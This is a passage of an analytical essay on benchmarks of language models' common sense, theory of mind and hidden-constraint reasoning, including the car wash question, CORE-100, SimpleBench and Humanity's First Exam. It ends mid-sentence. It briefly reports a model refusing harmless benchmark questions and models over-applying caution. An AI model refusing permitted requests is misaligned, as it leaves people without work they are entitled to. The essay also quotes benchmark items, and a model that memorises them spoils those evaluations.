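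Reasoning raised Claude's score from 7 to 10 points. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it himself and later reads the label, "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude replied that Jake would believe the label. When asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. De Haan and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and that reasoning helped it find the right answer more reliably. They cite an earlier finding that reasoning training mostly makes a model quicker to reach answers it could already reach in some attempts. They therefore think reasoning models have become more robust but have not acquired a new form of reasoning about minds.

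This is plausible, but the experiment gives it limited support. The question "Why?" may have given Claude a hint that its answer was wrong. Claude with reasoning switched off also differs from a model that never had reasoning training. The researchers say a better test would compare a reasoning model with the model it was built from, giving both many attempts at each question.

Results that they quote from another team also raise doubts about the gain in robustness. These come from a large set of reworded stories about moved objects:

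| | Character's belief is false | Character's belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

A program that assumed every character was wrong would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true beliefs. OpenAI's two reasoning models came closer to that pattern than GPT-4o did, so part of their success on false beliefs may come from assuming that characters are wrong. More reasoning effort lowered o3-mini's score on true beliefs, from 65.5% at low effort to 28.5% at high effort, but raised the full version of o1's score from 37% to 49%.

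Judging what another person can see may still be a wider weakness. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions covering 46 kinds of task, to be answered with only a letter. The best models, including GPT-5.1, scored above 80% overall, and accuracy on the older kinds of task was mostly between 90% and 100%. On questions about perception, the median was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the models must have favored particular wrong answers.

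### Finding out what someone believes

A solver can pass the standard cat story without considering beliefs, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which no such rule is enough. The player has to persuade a simple program to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts about them and withholding others. Which facts will work depends on the information the program already has and on its preferences.

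When the researchers showed OpenAI's o3 this information, it did very well. When it had to find out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both conditions. The harder condition also requires planning several messages ahead, so o3 may have failed at planning rather than at understanding the other player. In two further experiments, o3 was more persuasive than people were with human targets, who, unlike the program, can be swayed by rhetoric.

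### Inside the model

Ullman expected later models to pass the altered stories, but argued that a sceptic could still reasonably doubt that they had a theory of mind. People judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. For example, they don't feel rude ignoring a recorded "have a nice day". In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland investigated that process in Qwen2.5-14B. They studied its attention heads, small components that pick out earlier parts of a text and pass information from them forward. The model has 1,920 of them, 40 in each of 48 layers.

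In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, Alice watches the move. The researchers tested each head as follows:

1. Run the model on one story and save the head's output at the end of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the other story, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far this pushes the model towards the other street.

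Swapping a head's output should change the answer if the head carries information about whether Alice's belief is out of date, but also if it carries the name of the street. To tell these apart, the researchers used pairs of stories that differed only in whether her belief was out of date, only in the right answer, or in both. The heads that responded to an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The sum of the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the effects of changing both. The model seems to detect whether Alice's belief differs from the current state of the world, then retrieve the old or new location accordingly.

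The same heads also respond to outdated photographs and copies in code, which involve no beliefs. A photograph of the truck taken before it moves still shows Elm Avenue. In Python, if a is a list, `b = a.copy()` gives b a separate copy that stays the same when a changes, while `b = a` makes b change along with a. Across all the heads, the effects of an outdated belief correlated at 0.76 with those of an outdated photograph and at 0.90 with those of an outdated copy in code.

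The researchers also transferred the signal between tasks, because a correlation alone doesn't show that the heads do the same job in each. They measured how the output of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference while the model was reading about Alice. This shifted its answers 111% as much as a signal taken from belief stories, and a signal from code shifted them 75% as much. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On questions about photographs, the signal from code had only 23% of the effect of the signal from photographs. The tasks therefore share part of a mechanism, but not necessarily all of it.

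In people, a brain region above and behind the right ear responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many psychologists take this as evidence of a mechanism dedicated to thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such mechanism in Qwen, but they don't rule it out, because the heads they identified may not be the only ones involved. They repeated only some of the analyses in Google's Gemma 2 27B, with similar results.

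Their stories followed three simple templates, each with one change and one belief, so the model could still be relying on a very abstract template. They didn't test beliefs about other people's beliefs, characters who receive several updates, or stories like the transparent bag, where the model has to infer whether the character's belief is out of date. Stories of this last kind might show whether the model fails to detect the difference or detects it and retrieves the wrong answer.

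## The car wash question and hidden constraints

GPT-4 had trouble with stories about transparent containers when it had to infer what a character would recognise. A question that spread on social media in February 2026 also depends on something unstated. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

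Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did.

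Models sometimes gave the right answer for a bad reason. In the first, single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace those calories causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects quick human judgements online, give the same two options to 10,000 people. "Drive" got 71.5% of the votes. Seven of the 53 models did better than that. (The post says that 48 did worse, but its own scores give 46.)

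With so many voters, the sampling error is below one percentage point, but it is less clear why 28.5% chose "walk". Some may have missed the hidden constraint, as the models did, while others may have misread the question or pressed a button without caring. If everyone who paid attention chose "drive" and everyone else picked at random, then 57% of the voters picked at random, since half of them would have chosen "drive" by luck. The poll shows that people's quick answers to this question are often wrong, but not how many people would get it wrong if they thought about it. Because each person voted only once, the poll also can't confirm Wunderlich's suggestion that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, is as reliable as the average person.

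### Why "drive" is ambiguous

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, call an unstated requirement of this kind a hidden constraint. They argue that a right answer to the car wash question is weak evidence that a model accounted for the constraint. A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because driving is its safe default for any question about whether to walk or drive.

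Changing the errand distinguishes a model that responds to the constraint from one that always gives the safe answer. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home, so the first model will now output "walk" and the second will still output "drive".

Li and colleagues therefore score questions in pairs. Let p_A be how often a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the constraint is active. Let p_R be how often it chooses the same action after an edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

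$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get full marks on a test made up only of questions like the original. Balanced accuracy puts selectivity on the familiar scale where guessing scores 0.5, by averaging the accuracy on the two halves of the pair:

$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

On 100 such pairs, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action 92% of the time when the constraint was active and 31% of the time when it was absent. Its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61)/2 = 0.805. The people who rated the same pairs had a selectivity of 0.867. A test that used only the versions with an active constraint would have given GPT-5.4 a score about 11 points higher than its balanced accuracy.

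A model over-activates when it acts on a constraint that isn't there, and under-activates when it misses one that is. The ordinary score overstates the ability of any model that over-activates more often than it under-activates.

### Moving the car wash further away

Before building those pairs, Li and colleagues studied the car wash question in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking:

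$$s = \ln\frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

A positive score indicates a preference for walking. For comparison, the same models were asked about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, so a model that fully applied this constraint would prefer driving by about the same margin at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres. None of the seven models did this. Their preference for walking weakened as distance increased, much as it did for coffee, and the need to bring the car merely reduced that preference.

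| Model | Shortest distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash | Same for coffee | Average shift towards driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m | 2.5 |

At 100 metres, the first six models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. On average, they rated "walk" between nine times and about a million times as probable as "drive". GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its shift towards driving was no larger than most of the others'. It only slightly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its preference. Testing only the original question would have suggested that GPT-OSS-120B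 was the one model that recognised the hidden constraint.

The sloping curves are good evidence that distance still influenced the answers. Li and colleagues' claim that the constraint adds a roughly constant shift is less certain. They point to correlations of at least 0.80 between the car wash and coffee curves, but any two curves that fall with distance tend to correlate strongly. For Qwen3-8B, the shift was 8.8 at 10 metres, well above its average of 4.9.

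A model's preference can vary with distance without leading to a wrong answer. When the researchers asked about carrying a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance, even though the strength of their preference varied.

The models also had to answer without first reasoning in writing, even if they were trained to do so. The researchers added "Final:" after the prompt and measured the probabilities of the next word.

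### Beyond the car wash

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues put together 500 prompts with five kinds of hidden constraint and gave each one to 14 models ten times. The models scored an average of 84.2% on the 142 basic questions with an active constraint. Their lowest score, 61.5%, was on questions where an object had to be at the destination.

Stronger misleading cues also lowered accuracy. In 19 scenarios written with three levels of cue strength, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters from my front door", and 84.3% with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

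*BrainBench*, which has five questions in each of 20 categories, found the same weakness. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat fixed. Another asks whether to google the solution or phone the provider when the internet is down. The eight models tested averaged 40% on questions like the one about the boat, compared with 95% on questions about exponential growth. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right overall, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. Scores on a Chinese translation were only 2.6 points lower on average, so the English wording doesn't explain most of the errors.

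Three questions in *BrainBench* never got a correct answer from any model. Because the paper didn't test people, we can't tell whether these questions expose a weakness in the models or are badly written. The paper also says that each model answered every question ten times, but it reports 300 answers per model for 100 questions, which is three each. Consistency scores look better with three runs than they would with ten.

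### A hundred matched pairs

The 500 prompts included versions without the constraint, and accuracy on those was only 73.9%. Models may be too cautious, but the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, so something else in the wording might have caused the errors. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, which has 100 pairs of prompts with only a few words changed within each pair. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can easily carry.

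Five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators judged each version. A pair stayed in the set only if at least four of the five preferred the cautious action when the constraint was active and at least four preferred the other action when it was absent. Two more people had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers started with 141 candidates. The car wash scenario failed, was rewritten and failed again, and it appears on their list of rejects. The list doesn't show which requirement it missed, so the problem may have been the wording rather than disagreement about whether to drive.

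In July 2026, ten models answered each question seven times:

| | p_A (constraint active) | p_R (constraint removed) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
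| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models acted on absent constraints more often than they missed active ones, so the ordinary score overstated their performance. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an active constraint, which would place it first, but it acted on absent ones 18% of the time and came fourth on balanced accuracy. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth on the ordinary score to second on balanced accuracy, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth.

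**Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but one is often worse than the other.** Someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets it, but someone who walks to get their car washed has wasted the trip. A user who mostly wants plans that work could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1.

The raters' score of 0.867 is biased upward because the same ratings were used to choose the pairs. A pair was kept only if at least four out of five raters agreed on each version, so p_A couldn't be below 0.8 or p_R above 0.2. This guaranteed the raters a selectivity of at least 0.6, which is close to GPT-5.4's score of 0.61. New raters whose ratings weren't used to choose the pairs would probably score lower than 0.867. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters is well within the margin of error.

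Splitting the results by type of constraint shows that the two errors have different patterns. The last column is over-activation, so lower is better.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Correct when active, 500-prompt test | Correct when active, CORE-100 | Cautious when absent, CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
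| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

Models were too cautious about every type of constraint, but in CORE-100 they mostly missed constraints about presence. All of GPT-5.4's misses were of this type. It chose correctly on only 47% of tries at these questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. There were only 16 presence scenarios, so the percentages could easily change with a different set.

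Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 points higher when the prompt added a relevant fact, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry, than when it added an irrelevant one about the couch's fabric. The relevant fact made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which hadn't missed any constraints.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

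If models know that a car wash needs a car, a better prompt might be enough to make them use that knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the question 20 times with each and placing the car wash 100 metres away. Without extra instructions, the model never recommended driving. With a prompt stating that the user's car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving 30% of the time. This rose to 85% when the model was instead instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result, a format known as STAR.

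How the model described the task in writing seems to have made the difference between right and wrong answers. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same STAR instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials. When the instructions were placed inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in 0% or 30% of trials, depending on the user profile. That prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics. One reply from a related test began with "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be driven there. Jo concludes that giving the answer first stopped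 the reasoning from helping. This is plausible, but the two prompts differed in many other ways. Jo also didn't test the model without STAR, so we can't tell how much of Sonnet 4.6's perfect score came from the instructions.

Neither experiment included an errand like buying a gift card, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have looked like a complete success.

Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three prompts on four models, using both halves of the CORE-100 pairs. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.041.

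On the 500-prompt test, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama got worse at the questions with an active constraint, falling from 66.9% to 57.0%. Its overall gain came from other questions, mainly those where the constraint was absent.

GPT-5.4 had improved on both kinds of question in that test, but on CORE-100 the same prompt lowered its selectivity by 0.044. The answer format may be part of the reason, because CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line. A model that doesn't reason beforehand must therefore choose before it can list any conditions, much like the model in the interview product. The format can't explain everything, since GPT-OSS-120B reasons before answering and didn't benefit from any of the three prompts.

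Another prompt asked models to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. This made DeepSeek R1 much too cautious. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its accuracy on active constraints hardly changed, so a test with only active constraints would not have detected the problem.

The same bias can affect grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions mentioned the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free questions as wrong. When the instructions gave only the question, the right answer and the reply, it graded all 480 cases correctly.

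### Impossible requests full of numbers

Models do much worse when a request is impossible and they are given no workable alternative. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 such requests, each containing numbers that could prompt a calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not give a plan or figure that ignores it.

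Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Scores were lower on requests with more numbers. Wu and colleagues call the failure "salience bias" because prominent details distract the model from an unstated requirement.

These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong reasoning model had failed. When that model spotted the problem in a request, they had the request rewritten to hide it better. They didn't test people, who might also miss a carefully hidden problem in a paragraph of prices and schedules.

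The different format may explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, passed only 14.4% of these requests. It had to challenge the user without being asked, whereas on CORE-100 it had to choose between two actions, one of which worked.

Models sometimes noticed the problem and complied with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of all requests and passed 27.1%, so it complied about 62% of the time after recognising a trap. Wu and colleagues report a higher figure, 86.2%, because they leave out the cases where it recognised the trap and passed.

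To test whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues asked four models again about cases where they had noticed a problem but complied. When the new prompt revealed the trap or asked only about the underlying fact, more than 90% of the answers were right. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from models not using knowledge they have. The results support this for the retested cases, but the models had already noticed the problem in those, so the results provide little evidence about replies that never mentioned one.

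An instruction to check first whether a task was feasible raised the scores of both models that received it. But every request in the set is impossible, so the test can't show whether the same instruction makes models object to reasonable requests.

### The famous question today

Later models often get the car wash question right. By April 2026, Opper had launched a site where models answer and debate users' questions. In one session there, all six models, including GPT-5.4, chose "drive". In another, GPT-5.2 answered "drive", although it had answered "walk" ten times out of ten in February. Kimi K2.5 still recommended walking. In a third session, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose driving while another model argued for walking.

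The question was famous by then, and models trained after February may have learned the answer from online discussions such as one on Hacker News, where Jo counted 943 comments about it. In the unanimous session, Perplexity's Sonar Pro wrote that most models fail the "car wash test". Paired questions can help reveal memorisation, because a model that has only memorised "drive" will also recommend driving to buy the gift card.

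New questions about presence are a better guide to a model's reasoning than the famous car wash question, and a model can do well on either and poorly on the other. GPT-5.4 correctly recommended driving to the car wash but answered fewer than half of CORE-100's presence questions correctly. Kimi K2.5 wrongly recommended walking but got 96% of the same set right.

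## Easy questions answered every time: SimpleBench and Humanity's First Exam

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions much like the car wash question, about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. In one of the few public questions, Beth is frying an egg. She puts four ice cubes in the pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth, an average of five a minute. The solver has to say how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

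The right answer is zero, because ice melts in a pan hot enough to fry an egg, and a half-melted cube isn't whole. Five cubes a minute for four minutes makes 20 cubes, so 11 went in at the start of the third minute (20 − 4 − 5). Both 20 and 11 are among the six options.

Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the standard prompt on its *SimpleBench* page. The prompt describes the model as always picking "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on questions where the mistake is to do the arithmetic and ignore that ice melts.

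| | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The first two scores come from older copies of the SimpleBench website, and the June score from a newsletter by Doroshenko. The latest score comes from the browser company Tabbit's page *SimpleBench* (2026), which lists GPT-6 Astra Pro just behind at 86.5%.

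An early version of the SimpleBench site claimed that English speakers could score over 90%, but *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people averaged 83.7%. By 21 November 2026, the site had crossed out "Still Surpasses" in that title, along with the statement that people outperform every model tested.

The human score is too imprecise to show who is ahead when the gap is only a few points. Tabbit reports that each person answered 25 random questions, which makes 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if all 225 were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way. With so few answers per question, it's also impossible to tell whether wrong answers came from carelessness or unclear questions.

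An average over five runs also doesn't show whether a model misses the same questions each time. A model that scores 86.6% might always answer the same 184 questions correctly and miss the other 29, or it might occasionally miss any of them. Users could learn to avoid the model's weak spots in the first case, but they would have to check everything it wrote in the second.

### Families of easy questions

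Kelly and colleagues, a team mostly from Google DeepMind, designed Humanity's First Exam to measure this difference. It has 136 families of four prompts, each with a seed question and three variants that need the same skill. In one family, the seed shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of each word. One variant shows a neon sign and asks about the third letter, and another asks for the colour of every vowel. Because the answers differ, a model can't pass by repeating the same one.

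The researchers built the families in six steps:

1. They collected elementary mistakes by models that people had shared on social media, and used them to draw up a list of 23 simple skills.
2. They wrote 321 new seeds. Each had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it.
3. They wrote four variants of each seed, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once in four tries. This gave 315 complete families.
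4. They gave each seed to four people and dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three of them solved.
5. They checked the remaining 251 families and removed 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a variant that changed the task.
6. They dropped one variant from each of the last 136 families.

The fifth step removed nearly half of the families that had passed the human test. The last step dropped a variant that the check had flagged or, if it had flagged none, a redundant one that models often got right. This made some families harder.

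### Right once and right every time

Researchers use three measures for repeated tries at one prompt. Pass@1 is the chance that a single try is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A model that is right 80% of the time has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% and a pass^4 of 0.8⁴ = 41%. Pass@4 is the useful measure for someone who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest, such as a programmer who tries each version of a program until one works. A company that acts on every answer without checking it should look at pass^4 instead.

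Kelly and colleagues don't assume that tries are independent. They collect six answers to each prompt, count the correct ones (c), and calculate what would happen if they drew four of the six at random:

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - \frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

The denominator of each fraction is the number of ways to choose four answers out of six, which is 15. If five of the six answers are right, 5 of the 15 groups leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group contains at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%.

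The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 scores for the four prompts in a family, so it is the chance that all 16 answers are right. If a model answers three of the prompts correctly six times out of six and the fourth five times out of six, it is right 23 times out of 24, or 96%, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 = 33%.

There is also a lenient version, family pass@4, which is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right.

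### How far the scores fell

All 18 models in the main comparison scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure. Their strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The table shows the top five and a selection of the rest:

| | One try | Four tries at a prompt, all right | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
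| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Some failures were refusals rather than wrong answers. Excluding the harmless questions that Claude Opus 5.5 or its safety filter refused would raise the model's strict score by 4.4 points.

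The top five averaged 97% on a single try and 85.8% on the strict measure. The size of the fall depends on where the errors are:

| Where the 3% of errors fall | Strict score |
|---|---|
| At random on every try | 0.97¹⁶ = 61% |
| Always on the same prompts, which are scattered across families | 0.97⁴ = 88.5% |
| Always on the same prompts, which are grouped in a few families | 97% |

The measured 85.8% is close to the second row. Roughly 8.5 of the 11 points lost would disappear if the researchers asked one question per family instead of four, however often they repeated it. Unstable answers to the same prompt account for only a small part of the drop in these five models. Missing whole skills don't explain the drop well either, because a model that couldn't read coloured letters would miss all four prompts in that family, which would put the score nearer to the third row.

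Kelly and colleagues conclude from the lenient scores that leading models' failures rarely come from a lack of ability. That is too generous, since a model passes a family of four prompts by getting any one of them right once. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 97.9% when one right answer in four was enough, so trying again hardly ever helped. It got about a dozen of the 544 prompts wrong almost every time. Weaker models changed their answers more. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from prompts a model missed all six times and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

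Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three prompts in that family produced 11 failures in total. That variant may contain a detail that models reliably misread, or it may be harder than the others. The researchers had checked that it was clear and needed the same reasoning as the others, but they never gave it to people who didn't know the answer.

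### Mistakes about pictures

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors by cause, and Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and got a visual share of 72%. A large visual share is partly expected because 58% of the prompts include an image, but models were also less reliable on those prompts. The top nine models had strict scores between 83% and 97% on text prompts and between 64% and 89% on prompts with images.

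In 8% of the wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, as models did with altered riddles. Smaller models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Extra reasoning mostly helped with symbols, sums and strict instructions. The table compares strict scores at low effort and at the highest effort tested:

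| | Symbols and arithmetic | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57% → 98% | 84% → 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57% → 96% | 84% → 82% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55% → 98% | 67% → 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44% → 85% | 36% → 56% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 86% → 93% | 62% → 48% |

The image column covers only 51 families, so changes of a few points could be chance. Across all 18 models, more reasoning raised the strict score by 28.5 points on prompts with strict instructions and by 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. One likely reason is that a model can check a sum by writing it out again, but writing more about a picture doesn't help if the model misread it at the start.

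Much of the test is visual, so it gives only limited evidence about common sense and logic. The reasoning and language category has 18 families, of which four test everyday physical knowledge and two test logical deduction. No family on analogies passed the checks. Three models shared the best strict score in this category, 88.9%, equivalent to 16 of the 18 families.

### Would people get everything right?

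Four people answered each seed once, with pen and paper but no calculator or other tools, usually in about a minute. On the 136 seeds in the final test, 90.8% of their answers were right. All four solved 86 of these seeds, and three of the four solved each of the other 50. The researchers attributed all 50 misses to human error rather than flaws in the questions.

People's 90.8% probably overstates their accuracy, because it leaves out the seeds they found hardest; they scored 80.3% on all 315 candidates. For example, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, and three out of four left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. Even the 90.8% is below the 97% that the top five models averaged on a single try. The comparison is not exact, because the models' figure includes the variants, but the leading models scored about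 the same on seeds and variants.

There is no human score on the strict measure because nobody in the human test answered the same seed twice or saw a variant. The score would depend heavily on how people's mistakes are distributed. If people who are right 90.8% of the time make mistakes at random, they would get all 16 answers in a family right only 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). If each person always misses the same prompts and these are scattered across families, the figure would be 68% (0.908⁴). If the missed prompts are grouped in a few families, it would be close to 91%. All three estimates are below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, though a larger group of people might have scored higher on the seeds.

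Kelly and colleagues point out that the gap between the models' lenient and strict scores hardly changes when they count only the 86 families whose seed all four people solved. This doesn't show that people would be reliable on those families. If all the seeds were equally easy and people got one answer in ten wrong at random, all four would be right on 66% of the seeds (0.9⁴), which is close to the actual 63%. The unanimous seeds may therefore be no easier than the rest, and the models did slightly worse on them (89% on a single try, compared with 93% on the others).

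People and models seem to struggle with different skills. Across the 19 skills with at least five candidate seeds, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (correlation −0.64). People were most accurate on images, at 84%, and least accurate on symbols and arithmetic, at 76%. The pattern might not hold for ordinary questions.

The results therefore support the claim that even the best models still fail some elementary questions and that a high average hides this. They don't show that people are more reliable. A company that wants software to read thousands of forms without supervision needs the model's strict score, but it would also need a strict score for people to know whether replacing its clerks would mean more mistakes.

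People remember questions they have already answered, but using variants of each question would partly solve this problem. Researchers could give each person each of the four prompts in a family once, spread over several days and mixed with other questions, and count how often all four answers are right. They can already calculate the same figure for the models from existing answers.

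## Matching the pattern of human judgements: CogGym

Unlike the questions in Humanity's First Exam, many everyday judgements have no right answer. If a driver runs a red light and hits a car that was speeding, people can reasonably disagree about how much blame each driver deserves. Researchers can still compare a model with people on such questions by checking whether its answers rise and fall with theirs across cases.

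### How far people agree about common sense

People often disagree even about statements that somebody considered obvious. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) had 2,046 online workers rate 4,407 short statements from seven sources, including two AI datasets. Each worker rated 50 statements, so about 23 people saw each one. They said whether they agreed with the statement and whether they thought most other people would. Only 12 of 21 people agreed, for example, that "eighty percent of success is showing up".

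The study gives every person two scores. Consensus is how often they side with the majority, and awareness is how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. "Commonsensicality" combines the two:

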